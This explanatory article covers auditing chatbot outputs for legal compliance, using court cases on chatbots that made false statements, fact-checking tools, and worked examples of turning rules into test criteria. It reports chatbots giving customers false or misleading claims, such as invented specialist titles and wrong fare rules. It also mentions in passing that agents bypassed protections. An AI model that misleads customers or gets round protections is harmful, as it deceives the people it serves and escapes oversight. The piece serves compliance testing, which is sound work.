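# Auditing language model outputs for regulatory compliance

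## What an output audit tests, and who answers for the output

An output audit is a structured test of whether the text a deployed language model writes meets stated legal or policy requirements. The auditor puts questions to the system, collects the answers and decides whether each one complies. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies use them to answer customers, draft advertisements and prepare decisions, often in fields where the law closely regulates wording.

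Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen, Germany, that sells minimally invasive cosmetic treatments, ran a website chatbot that answered visitors' questions and offered them appointments. The company's two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". On 3 April 2025 a visitor asked whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the chatbot replied that they were. When asked which title they held, it answered that they were specialists in aesthetic medicine, and in reply to a third question it called them specialists for aesthetic treatments. Neither man had completed specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the company. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making these claims, in a judgment the association has published.

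The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that puts a model in front of users or staff. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. According to the clinic, an outside firm, Curia Consulting, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot for it. Contractors like this often build on a general-purpose model that another company trained. The source documents were the clinic's web pages and its list of frequently asked questions, stored in a database that the chatbot drew on. The rule was section 5 of Germany's Act Against Unfair Competition, which forbids misleading commercial statements, including those about a trader's qualifications, that could lead consumers into a transaction they would otherwise not have made. In an audit, the judge is whoever decides whether an output meets a requirement, either a person or another model. Nobody in Recklinghausen judged the chatbot's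 outputs until a court did so a year after it went live.

### Accuracy, groundedness and legal conformity

An auditor can test an answer for factual accuracy, groundedness and legal conformity. An answer is factually accurate if its statements are true, and grounded if the source documents given to the model support those statements. It is legally conformant if giving it to this person, in this setting and at this time, meets the rules that apply.

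The clinic's chatbot failed on all three counts. Its statements were false, misleading and unsupported by any source, since the website had never described the directors as specialists. The site did say that some employed doctors, a few of whom had since left, held the title of specialist in plastic, reconstructive and aesthetic surgery, and the chatbot may have taken the phrase from there.

An answer can be grounded in its source data, accurate, or lawful without being all three. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that a savings account pays 4 per cent. The answer is grounded if the rate sheet in the bank's database gives the same figure, but it is false if the bank cut the rate last week and nobody replaced the sheet. If the chatbot somehow gives the new rate while the old sheet is still in the database, the answer is accurate but ungrounded, and the bank cannot tell why it was right.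 An accurate, grounded answer can still be unlawful, for instance because it leaves out a warning that the rules require.

Accuracy is sometimes a legal requirement. UK law requires personal information to be accurate, and the Data Protection Act 2018 defines "inaccurate" as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", so a literally correct statement fails if it misleads. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, discusses this requirement in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The ICO notes that fetching relevant documents for a model before it answers can improve accuracy, but that the model still predicts text by probability and may invent or misread facts. Checking the documents is therefore not enough, as in the case of the clinic,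 whose chatbot gave wrong answers even though its documents were correct.

### The steps of an audit

The auditor first chooses which rules to test the outputs against. For the clinic, these would include the ban on misleading statements about qualifications, and probably the rules on medical advertising, prices and personal data. The auditor then rewrites each requirement as a criterion specific enough for a judge to mark each output pass or fail. "Answers must not mislead" is too vague for two people to apply consistently. "The answer gives no doctor a specialist title that the doctor does not hold" is much easier to apply consistently if the judge has a list of the doctors and their titles.

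Next the auditor collects outputs by prompting the system in the form customers use. Each test case consists of a prompt, its context and the criteria the answer must meet. The three questions to the clinic's chatbot differed only slightly but drew three different false titles, which is a good reason to ask the same thing in many ways. A judge marks the answers, and the auditor uses the marks to estimate a violation rate. If 6 answers out of 200 gave a false title, the estimate would be 3 per cent, with a margin of error that depends on the number of answers and how the auditor picked the questions.

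The last step is to act on the result. The deployer may hold back a launch, correct a document, change the chatbot's instructions or switch it off, and should then test again. When the consumer association complained, the clinic took its chatbot offline and had it altered. A new instruction required neutral replies to any question containing "Facharzt", the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter blocked the word in answers. According to the judgment, the chatbot could no longer make claims of the kind at issue. An auditor would still want to rerun the questions, at least to check whether the chatbot now called the two men "plastic surgeons" instead.

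A violation rate is an engineering measure that gives the deployer an idea of how often it is exposed to legal claims, but a low rate is not in itself a defence. The court in Hamm based its order on three answers, and the clinic faces a penalty of up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition.

Two other activities have similar names. In one, a bank might ask a language model which passages in its loan contracts or advertisements conflict with the law. This uses the model to test the bank's documents. It is easy to confuse with an output audit because output audits often use one model to judge another model's answers.

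The other activity is auditing a developer's internal processes, such as its training data records, risk assessments and complaint handling. The ICO's supervision of large AI developers is closer to this. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, have made or promised changes to how they handle personal data. The changes include clearer information about how that data is used, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher checks on the developers' safeguards. They may be valuable, but they would not have revealed that a clinic's chatbot was inventing specialist titles.

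### Law, guidance and company policy

It helps to record the source of each requirement beside its criterion, because the consequences of a breach depend on the source. A breach of binding law exposes the company to courts and regulators. According to the law firm MME (2026), a chatbot's incorrect statements about products, prices or delivery can lead to cease-and-desist orders, contractual obligations, warranty claims, damages and fines. Some legal duties apply whether or not an answer is true. Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which the firm also cites, has required since 2 August 2026 that users be informed they are communicating with an AI.

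Guidance sets out how a regulator reads the law and what it expects of companies. A company that departs from guidance has not necessarily broken the law, though it may have to justify the departure if the regulator investigates. A regulator's publications also vary in weight. The ICO's January 2026 report does not count as formal guidance, according to JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*. The ICO's *Next steps* announces a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making, which will carry more weight. An auditor who turns a sentence of the January report into a criterion and reports every failure as a breach of law overstates the result, unless the sentence repeats an existing statutory duty, as some do. For example, the ICO's *Innovation opportunities* describes data protection compliance as a legal requirement and a minimum threshold for all developers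 and deployers, which is true whatever the standing of the report.

A company's own policy is often stricter than the law, and breaching it normally leads only to an internal correction. For example, if the clinic's chatbot now correctly told a patient that an employed dermatologist was a "Facharzt", the answer would break the clinic's new instruction but no statute. A policy becomes legally significant when the company describes it incorrectly to a customer.

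### Who is responsible for a chatbot's statements

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned an answer from the airline's chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page of the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but did not get it.

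Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

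The decision has become a standard reference, although it rests on rather little evidence. Air Canada gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision does not establish that a language model wrote the answer. The airline also relied on contract terms that it did not submit. The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, under which a company must take reasonable care that its statements are accurate and not misleading. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could at least argue that it had taken such care.

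The clinic in the Hamm case offered a fuller defence, arguing that its chatbot worked autonomously, by statistical calculation, so no human decided any single answer. It added that nobody could establish what had caused the error, and that a prudent business would have had no reason to take precautions against it. The court upheld the claim against the clinic in full. German competition law applies to a company's "conduct", which the court read broadly to include the use of technical means. It relied on a 2021 decision by the Federal Court of Justice, which treated the output of a contract-generating program as the act of the company behind it. The Hamm court acknowledged that the older program assembled passages written by people and that the chatbot perhaps did not, but found that this difference did not matter.

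The court ruled against the clinic because the clinic could set the limits within which the chatbot answered. The court took the ease of the later repair as proof of that control. It also regarded the contractor as acting on the clinic's behalf, so the contractor's involvement did not help the clinic. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reads the Canadian and German decisions together as early signs that judges will treat chatbot statements like any other content on a company's website. The German ruling was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the clinic had permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

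On 28 May 2026, about two weeks after the Hamm judgment, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), decided a case in which Google both supplied the AI and made it available to the public. Google's search engine shows AI Overviews, which are short generated summaries with links to web pages. The search box suggested combining the name of a Munich publishing house with the German word for "scam". That search produced a summary that began by confirming the suspicion and then associated the publisher with companies to which it had no connection. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that users could follow the links and check.

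The court treated the summary as Google's own statement, mainly because it made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The AI had also reworded and reordered the material. The first source listed did not mention the publisher. The court held that people remain responsible for their statements even if readers could disprove them through further research, and that a summary everyone had to verify would be of little use. It also noted that Google could have checked the summary against the linked pages, which is essentially a groundedness test, but had not done so even after the publisher complained. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability much more unusual. The ruling is an interim injunction, and So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, reported that Google was set to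 appeal.

Whether an audit can serve as a defence depends partly on whether the legal rule requires fault. Moffatt won because the airline had not taken reasonable care. The Munich court applied a rule that lets it order a company to stop even if the company is not at fault, so careful testing would not have protected Google from the order. Care may matter again when penalties are decided, since the order in Hamm threatens payment only for culpable breaches. A deployer with a record of regular audits would presumably be better placed at that point than one without.

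Claimants do not always win. On 1 June 2026, LG Berlin II (2026) refused a perfume company's request under trademark and competition law for an interim injunction over AI-generated content about imitation scents. The law is less settled in the United States. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false statements by Google's AI. The court has not decided whether Google is liable.

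The ICO has taken a position close to that of the German courts. In its January report, it rejects the idea that AI agents are legal entities that an organisation could blame for errors. It concedes that developers and deployers don't fully control how these systems behave, but says they still control whether to deploy them and how much risk to tolerate. In October 2026, after agents had bypassed protections in several reported cases, Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, repeated the point. Stan quotes him as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

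In the ICO's view, suppliers should have good governance in place before they sell a system and should make sure it suits the customer's task, but organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of any agents they "develop, deploy or integrate". A deployer therefore cannot rely on the developer's tests alone. The answer a customer receives also depends on the deployer's documents, instructions and filters, which the developer may never have seen.

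## Why a true and well-sourced answer can still break the law

A company that tests its chatbot's answers automatically often starts with a fact-checker, a program that compares each answer with the documents it should be based on. Fact-checkers have become fairly good at this, but a high score is still weak evidence that an answer is lawful, because many rules about what a company may tell people apply whether or not the statement is true.

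### How a fact-checker scores an answer

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) presents a fact-checker for answers about the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Suppose, for example, that a customer of a US brokerage firm asks the firm's chatbot what she would earn next year if she moved $20,000 from her savings account into a bond fund. The chatbot replies: "The fund returned 5.2 per cent in 2023, 5.4 per cent in 2024 and 5.3 per cent in 2025. Your savings account paid 4 per cent in 2025. On $20,000, the fund would have earned you $260 more last year." The firm's database holds the fund's fact sheet and the bank's published rates, and the answer matches both.

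FinGround first splits an answer into atomic claims, statements small enough to be right or wrong on their own. This answer has five: three yearly returns, the savings rate and the $260 difference. FinGround then sorts each claim into one of six types: numerical, temporal, comparative, computational (results of arithmetic), regulatory (references to rules) and entity-attribute (for example, who holds which post).

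The program then looks for evidence. For a number, it extracts the value, unit, period and company or product, and searches the tables for a matching cell. It labels a claim "supported" if the evidence entails it, "contradicted" if the evidence conflicts with it, and "unverifiable" if it finds nothing relevant. For a computational claim, it picks the likely formula from a library of 47, fetches the inputs and recalculates, accepting any result within 0.5 per cent. Here it would calculate (5.3% − 4%) × $20,000 = $260.

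The score is the hallucination rate, after the usual word for a model's unsupported statements:

hallucination rate = (contradicted claims + unverifiable claims) ÷ all claims × 100

The evidence supports all five claims, so the answer has a hallucination rate of 0, or a groundedness score of 100 per cent.

FinGround also rewrites the claims that fail. On three public sets of financial questions, 3.6 to 4.9 per cent of the claims in its answers lacked support, compared with 15.2 to 22.4 per cent for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, when it was told to reason step by step. Part of the gain came from better document search. When GPT-4o received the same documents as FinGround, its rate on one set fell from 18.6 to 11.3 per cent, still about three times FinGround's.

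The checker also makes mistakes. It found 90.2 per cent of the faulty claims in 1,200 test answers that financial experts had marked claim by claim. It found only 71.4 per cent of the wrong figures that were within 5 per cent of the right one, so it could easily miss a savings rate misstated as 4.1 per cent instead of 4 per cent. Hedges such as "approximately" caused about half of its false alarms, which is a problem because rules in this field often call for cautious wording.

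Even judged only on facts, a system with a low hallucination rate can give wrong answers. FinGround's accuracy was only 75.1 per cent on the question set where 3.6 per cent of claims lacked support. Presumably, an answer can be wrong even when all its claims are supported. Different measures of accuracy also give different results. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, tested a small 2024 model from Meta on 100 questions about the chip company NVIDIA's 2023 annual report. Another model judged 83 per cent of the answers factually correct, while a program that compared the first number in each answer with the first in the reference found a match in only 38 per cent. That program fails when the units differ, so it would reject "$26.97 billion" if the reference read "26,974 million".

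Guo and colleagues describe FinGround as a verification tool, "not a compliance certification system". A "supported" claim agrees with its source, which may be wrong. The tool's regulatory type covers references to rules, such as a mention of an SEC rule that does not exist. Whether an answer complies with a real rule depends on who is speaking, to whom, for what purpose, in which country and on what date, and on what the answer leaves out. FinGround does not check these factors because it splits the answer into claims, and none of them is a claim in the answer.

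### True statements that mislead

The EU's main law on misleading sales practices is *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Under Article 6(1), a practice that deceives the average consumer, or is likely to, is misleading "even if the information is factually correct". The deception must concern a listed subject, such as the product's main characteristics, its price or the trader's qualifications, and the practice must be likely to lead the consumer to a "transactional decision" that he or she would not otherwise have taken. *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, quotes the definition of that term, which covers decisions on whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, including a decision to do nothing.

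A training company's chatbot might write, "Nine in ten people who completed our course passed the exam." The company's records support the statement, but if two thirds of those who enrolled dropped out, many readers will overestimate their chances of passing. A fact-checker would match the figure to the records and approve it. To find fault with the answer, a judge would need the drop-out rate, which the answer omits, and a view of what an average reader would conclude.

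A choice of true figures can mislead in the same way. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, addresses this in its published answers to questions about its communications rule. When an investment programme has sold only some of its holdings, FINRA expects a firm that shows the return on any holding sold to show the returns on every holding sold, with equal prominence, since leaving out the poor ones would mislead. It also considers an average of those returns generally misleading, because it may hide bad results.

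Article 6(1) of the directive covers the "overall presentation" of a message, but splitting an answer into claims discards its tone, order and emphasis. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) cites an experiment by Okoso and colleagues in which the tone of AI-written text changed people's decisions regardless of what they already knew. The paper uses the phrase "not inaccurate" for outputs that contain no factual error but still steer the reader, such as product recommendations inside ordinary answers. ChatGPT users reported a link to a nutrition programme in a conversation about sushi, which an OpenAI engineer attributed to hallucination. A recommendation can give the correct product name, price and link and still involve a misleading omission under Article 7(2). This applies if a trader fails to identify the commercial intent of a practice, the context does not reveal it, and consumers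 are likely to decide differently as a result.

The audience matters too. If a trader could reasonably foresee that a practice is likely to distort only the decisions of people who are particularly vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, Article 5(3) requires the court to take the standpoint of an average member of that group. Articles 8 and 9 cover harassment, coercion and undue influence, and make timing, persistence and the exploitation of a known misfortune relevant. A fact-checker would give "Funeral plans cost 6 per cent more from Monday" the same score on a price page and in a chatbot message. It may be true and harmless on the price page, but it could amount to an aggressive practice if the chatbot sends it for the fifth time to a customer who has just mentioned a death in the family.

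### Missing warnings and missing balance

Rules on advertising medicines and investments ban deception and also prescribe part of the content. In the United States, section 202.1 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires prescription drug advertisements to give a "true statement" about side effects, effectiveness and contraindications (conditions that rule out using the drug). According to omb.report's *§ 202.1 Prescription-drug advertisements*, an advertisement fails this requirement if it is false or misleading on these subjects. It also fails if it describes the benefits at greater length than the law demands without a fair balance of true information about the risks, or if it leaves out material facts, including the consequences of using the drug as advertised.

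An accurate sentence may therefore not be a "true statement" in the legal sense. A manufacturer's chatbot might write, "In our trial, patients had half as many migraine days", without mentioning any risks. That sentence could match the trial report exactly and still break the rule. An answer meets the rule's balance requirement if it covers risks in depth and detail comparable to the benefits, so a judge has to weigh one part of the answer against another. Scoring each claim separately doesn't make that comparison.

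The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces this rule. In September 2025 it announced that it was sending thousands of warning letters to drug companies, and about 100 cease-and-desist letters over deceptive advertisements. The amount of risk information an advertisement needs depends on the medium. According to the FDA's *Rx Promos Webinar June 2024* (2024), a television or radio advertisement must state the major risks and either summarise the rest or make adequate provision for people to get the full labelling. The FDA wants to remove the second option. RAPS's *Experts ending adequate provision would shut down prescription drug ads* reports that the agency scheduled a proposed rule on this for December 2026, though it does not always keep to its timetable. If the rule takes effect, a script that used to comply could become unlawful even though neither the drug nor the facts about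 it have changed.

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* has comparable requirements for investments. A firm's communications must be fair and balanced, suit their audience, and not omit a material fact if the omission would make them misleading in context. The rule binds only FINRA's member firms, so the same sentence from a newspaper's chatbot would not breach it. In May 2024 FINRA confirmed that firms are as responsible for AI-generated text as for text a person writes, and that chatbot messages must meet the same standards.

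A link to the missing information may not help. FINRA lets firms put further explanation behind a link if the message itself is fair and balanced, but they can't use the link to correct a message that misleads on its face. Air Canada lost its case even though its chatbot had linked to the right page. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is more flexible, since Article 7(3) takes account of limits on space or time and of what the trader did to inform consumers by other means. A chat window has few such limits, so a deployer would probably find it hard to rely on Article 7(3).

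Some breaches cannot be detected from the text alone. Under FINRA's rule, a written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, and a qualified supervisor at the firm must normally approve it before use. Exceptions include messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote a product. Without that approval, a promotional chatbot answer could therefore break the rule once it reaches a 26th retail investor within 30 days.

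### True statements the law forbids

The rules above would allow most of these true statements if the company added something, but other rules forbid the statement itself. Article 10(1) of *Regulation (EC) No 1924/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) bans health claims about foods unless the EU has authorised and listed them. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 432/2012* (2012) lists permitted claims. Jukes, who runs a food-law website at the University of Reading, explains that every authorised claim first had to pass a scientific assessment by the European Food Safety Authority. The Authority has yet to assess many claims about plant ingredients, so a claim missing from the list is not necessarily false.

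In 2015 the European Commission refused to authorise claims that glucose contributes to normal energy metabolism, although the food safety authority had accepted the science. The Commission did not want to encourage people to eat more sugar, and the Court of Justice upheld its refusal in *Dextro Energy v Commission* (2017). If a confectioner's chatbot writes, "Glucose contributes to normal energy metabolism", the statement is unlawful even though it is true and easy to source. Article 1(2) in EUR-Lex's consolidated text applies the ban to commercial communications, so a biology textbook can contain the same sentence.

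Banks have to report suspicious transactions to the authorities and must not warn the customer. Section 333A of the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence for people in banks and other regulated businesses to reveal such a report if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. A chatbot with access to the case file might tell the customer "Your transfer is on hold because we have reported it to the National Crime Agency" because the file shows that this is true.

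Under privacy law, whether an answer is legal can depend on who receives it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows a company to disclose personal data only on one of the legal grounds in Article 6, and Article 9 sets stricter conditions for health data. A clinic's chatbot might write, "Yes, Ms Keller has an appointment with our dermatologist on Tuesday", which the clinic's calendar confirms. That answer would be a useful reminder to Ms Keller, but giving it to her employer would probably breach the GDPR.

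Investment rules also limit some true figures to certain audiences. FINRA has allowed a fund company to show the past performance of similar accounts under the same manager, but only in material sent solely to institutional investors, such as large pension plans. It also lets firms quote an internal rate of return, a standard measure of yearly yield, for a private fund already operating. For a new fund with no operations, it treats the same measure as a forbidden projection, even if the firm has calculated it carefully.

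The law often allows only licensed people to give advice. Section 19 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bans anyone from carrying on regulated activities, such as advising people on particular investments, without authorisation or an exemption. A good adviser might tell a client, "At 63, you should sell your airline shares," but the same advice could be an offence if it came from the chatbot of an unauthorised budgeting app. A fact-checker may find no claim to verify in it, because advice is not really true or false. Similarly, software that offers diagnoses may itself need approval as a medical device.

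A licensed speaker has further duties. FINRA notes that when a US brokerage firm uses AI to recommend a security to a retail customer, it must follow Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule that requires the firm to act in the customer's best interest. Under the same regulation, the SEC presumes a violation if a brokerage firm that is not also registered as an investment adviser uses the word "adviser" in its name. If such a firm's chatbot introduces itself as a "savings adviser", it may therefore create a compliance problem regardless of what it says about savings.

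### Outdated and unauthorised sources

Groundedness scores compare an answer with the documents the system retrieved, so they do not show whether the system should have used those documents. Arora and colleagues point out that in regulated settings such as banking, a grounded answer can rest on a stale, unauthorised or misattributed source. Their evaluation library, AuditKIT, includes seven checks for this and related problems. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the brokerage chatbot.

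| Check | Condition for passing | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence | The system retrieved every document the answer needs | It found the fund's returns but not its risk sheet |
| Retained evidence | Those documents were still in the text the model received | A length limit cut off the risk sheet |
| Freshness | All documents were current on the relevant date | The savings rate came from last year's rate sheet |
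| Access rights | The user had a right to all documents | The answer drew on another customer's statement |
| Citations | The cited passages exist and support the answer | The page in the citation does not mention 2024 |
| Numbers | The figures are correct | The difference came out as $290 |
| Abstention | The system declined to answer if the question was unanswerable, and answered it otherwise | It gave a return for a year the documents do not cover |

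A program runs these checks without using a model. It compares a record of what the system retrieved with a dated copy of the document collection. It also needs a test case that specifies the sufficient documents, the correct citations, the organisation or customer whose data the system may use, and the date. If this information is missing, the check returns "unknown" instead of a pass or a fail. This makes the results easy to reproduce, but someone has to prepare each case properly.

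The access check could prevent the disclosure about Ms Keller, and the freshness check would catch an old rate sheet. But the check on retained evidence covers only what reaches the model, so it would miss a risk sheet that the model receives but leaves out of its answer. The abstention check can give the wrong result. Because the bank's file explains why the transfer is on hold, the check would treat the question as answerable and mark a lawful refusal as a failure, unless the author of the test case had labelled the question as one to decline.

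### Accurate or not, lawful or not

The table gives an example of each combination. Three come from EU consumer law, and the unlawful false statement is the one from the clinic in Recklinghausen.

| | Lawful | Unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | "A third of those who enrolled completed our course, and nine in ten of them passed." | "Nine in ten people who completed our course passed the exam", from a company whose chatbot leaves out the drop-out rate |
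| **Inaccurate** | "Our coffee will wake the dead." | "Our directors are specialists in aesthetic medicine." |

Article 5(3) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive allows statements like the one about coffee. It describes exaggeration and statements not meant to be taken literally as a "common and legitimate advertising practice". Some plain errors are lawful too, because Article 6(1) treats a false statement as misleading only if it is likely to change a consumer's decision to buy. If a shop's chatbot says the shop was founded in 1987 when it was founded in 1988, the error is unlikely to do that. A fact-checker would fail both answers, so a deployer who uses its score to measure compliance will get false alarms as well as missed violations.

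The same exaggeration can be lawful for one company and unlawful for another. FINRA bans exaggerated claims in all communications by its members, so a brokerage firm that advertises "the best fund in the universe" takes a risk that a coffee shop advertising "the best coffee in the universe" does not.

### A fully grounded answer that breaks three rules

The answer about the bond fund scored 100 per cent. Suppose the fund's fact sheet also shows a 9 per cent loss in 2022, and deposit insurance covers the savings account but not the fund. Suppose too that the chatbot gives the same comparison to several hundred customers a month, which makes it a retail communication. The answer then appears to break three parts of FINRA's rule.

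An answer that reports three good years but omits the loss in the year before gives a poor idea of the risk, even if everything it says is true and well sourced. Paragraph (d)(1)(A) forbids a firm to omit a material fact if the omission makes the message misleading.

The comparison is also incomplete. Paragraph (d)(2) requires a comparison between investments to disclose all material differences, including safety, insurance and fluctuation of principal or return. The answer compares only the returns, but the customer could lose part of her $20,000 in the fund, while the savings account has no such market risk.

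Finally, paragraph (d)(1)(F) forbids communications that imply that past performance will recur. The customer asked about next year and the chatbot replied with figures from the past three years, which implied that the fund would perform similarly, even though the chatbot never wrote that it would earn 5 per cent. A judge who saw only the answer could easily miss this. A specialist would probably find further faults, since paragraph (d)(5) requires standardised performance figures and the maximum sales charge when a firm quotes the returns of most mutual funds.

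If the chatbot also mentioned the loss in 2022 and the lack of insurance, and warned that returns vary, its answer would come much closer to compliance. The groundedness score would still be 100 per cent, so the deployer could not tell from the score that this answer was better.

### Accuracy as a legal duty

The law often requires accuracy, and in those cases a fact-check is direct evidence about compliance. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR makes accuracy a principle of data protection, and Article 16 gives people a right to have wrong data about them corrected. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate. If a bank's chatbot tells staff that a customer missed a payment she made, the bank may be in breach simply because the statement is false.

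These duties cover only part of what chatbots write. The GDPR protects personal data, which does not include a fund's returns. Even for personal data, accuracy is one of several principles, alongside lawfulness, purpose limitation and confidentiality. The answer about Ms Keller's appointment is accurate but may still violate the others. The AI Act's accuracy requirement applies only to high-risk uses, for example in employment and education. Li and colleagues point out that consumer advice and health information largely fall outside it. Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy from the system, which does not determine whether a particular answer is lawful.

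Li and colleagues think regulators' emphasis on accuracy can do harm. As a system becomes more accurate, its users check it less, so they are more likely to accept the remaining errors. This is a good reason not to advertise a groundedness score to customers. They also argue that EU and US law both leave outputs that are harmful but not false largely unregulated, although they acknowledge that the US ban on deceptive practices could apply to misleading answers case by case.

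Li and colleagues' argument seems too strong for the EU. Their comparison focuses on the AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. But the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has covered factually correct but deceptive statements since 2005, and the March 2024 amended version, given in Better Regulation's *Article 6 Misleading actions*, keeps that wording. Their argument works better for answers that don't concern a purchase, such as a slanted summary of a political dispute.

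### Retrieving the rule along with the facts

A more practical suggestion is to put the rules into the database, so that the brokerage chatbot retrieves FINRA's rule together with the fact sheet and can write an answer that satisfies both. This might well improve its answers, though experiments are needed to test whether models reliably apply the rules they receive. The groundedness score would still not measure compliance. The fact sheet and the bank's rates support the $260 figure whether or not the rule is among the documents, because a rule about fair comparisons neither confirms nor contradicts a statement about returns. To use the rule, the auditor needs a criterion for whether an answer satisfies it and a judge to apply that criterion.

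Retrieving a whole rule is also hard, because rules often refer to other texts. FINRA's paragraph on fund performance refers to two SEC rules, the drug advertising rule refers to section 502(n) of a separate act, and the ban on health claims refers to another chapter and to the lists of authorised claims. Legal texts also go out of date. The UK government's legislation website carries the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive in its original 2005 wording. The EU has since added environmental and social characteristics to the subjects in Article 6(1), so a chatbot that retrieved the older text could miss the rule that applies to a claim about a product's carbon footprint.

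Even a complete and current rule has to be applied to facts that are in neither the rule nor the answer, such as how many customers have received the same answer this month, whether the company holds a licence, whether the bank has reported a transaction, and whether the person asking is Ms Keller. The auditor has to get these facts from the deployer and write them into the test case.

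## Turning legal text into pass-or-fail criteria

A single article of a law may impose a duty, list two exceptions and refer to another article for a definition. The auditor first finds the provisions that apply, then splits each into its conditions, exceptions and required acts. The auditor turns these into questions in a checklist or a decision tree, where each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. For each question at the end of a branch, the auditor also states what evidence would settle it.

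### A worked rule: who approved the statement

Australia's Modern Slavery Act 2018 requires large companies to publish a yearly statement on the risk of forced labour and similar abuses in their operations and supply chains. A company might have a language model draft this statement, and the Act requires the right people to approve it. *Judging by the Rules* (Xu, Arodi and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics that experts derived from the Act, and the extended version (2025) prints the approval rubric in full.

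Approval must come directly from the company's principal governing body, usually its board of directors, which can't delegate the task to a person or a committee. The statement must also make this clear, so generic wording fails. "Considered by the board" is not enough, and neither is approval by a senior executive on the board's behalf. Statements that cover several companies have alternatives, the last of which works as an exception. As a decision tree, the rule looks like this:

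1. Does the statement cover more than one reporting company? If not, go to question 2. If so, go to question 3.
2. Does it state that the company's governing body approved it? If so, it passes. If not, it fails.
3. Does it state that the governing body of every company it covers approved it? If so, it passes. If not, go to question 4.
4. Does it state that the governing body of a parent that controls all these companies approved it? If so, it passes. If not, go to question 5.
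5. Were both of these routes impracticable, did the governing body of at least one company approve the statement, and does the statement explain this choice? If all three are true, it passes. Otherwise it fails.

The draft contains only some of the evidence a judge needs. Question 1 also requires a list of the reporting companies, and question 4 also requires a chart of who owns them. A draft with an invented board approval would pass a criterion that checks only its wording, so the auditor needs a second criterion requiring any approval in the draft to match the board's minutes.

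The test cases can all use the same prompt, "Draft the approval paragraph of our modern slavery statement", with different facts in the context.

| Facts in the context | An answer that passes | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| One company, whose minutes record the board's approval | "The Board of Directors approved this statement on 4 March." | "The Board considered this statement on 4 March." |
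| One company, whose leadership committee approved the statement without the board | A reply that the board still has to approve it | "The Executive Leadership Committee approved this statement." |
| Three subsidiaries, whose parent's board approved the statement | A paragraph that names the parent's board and says that it controls all three | "Our leadership approved this statement." |
| Three subsidiaries, one of whose boards approved the statement, with a note on why the other routes were impracticable | A paragraph that names that board and gives the reason | The same paragraph without the reason |

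In the second case, which is easy to forget, no lawful approval paragraph exists yet, so a model that tries to be helpful will probably write an unlawful one.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a similar way of building test suites for eligibility rules. Experts write cases with an expected outcome and tag each as an ordinary, edge or corner case, where corner cases test chains of exceptions. They rerun the whole suite whenever someone revises a rule. *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements* (2026) uses a model to generate tests from financial rules, with instructions to include cases that succeed, cases that fail and cases at a rule's boundary. The instructions also tell the model to produce nothing if a rule is untestable, which is sensible because a made-up test would give false comfort.

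Even the approval rubric is open to dispute. The introduction to *Judging by the Rules* also accepts attribution to the chief executive, but the rubric rules out approval by an individual. A bus operator wrote that the boards of the three reporting entities covered by its statement had approved it. The dataset marks this sentence as a failure, and an automated judge explained that "boards" might mean a group of people rather than a governing body. But the first way to approve a joint statement is for each company's board to approve it, so the mark is hard to reconcile with the rubric. Perhaps the annotator thought one board was missing, because the excerpt names four companies.

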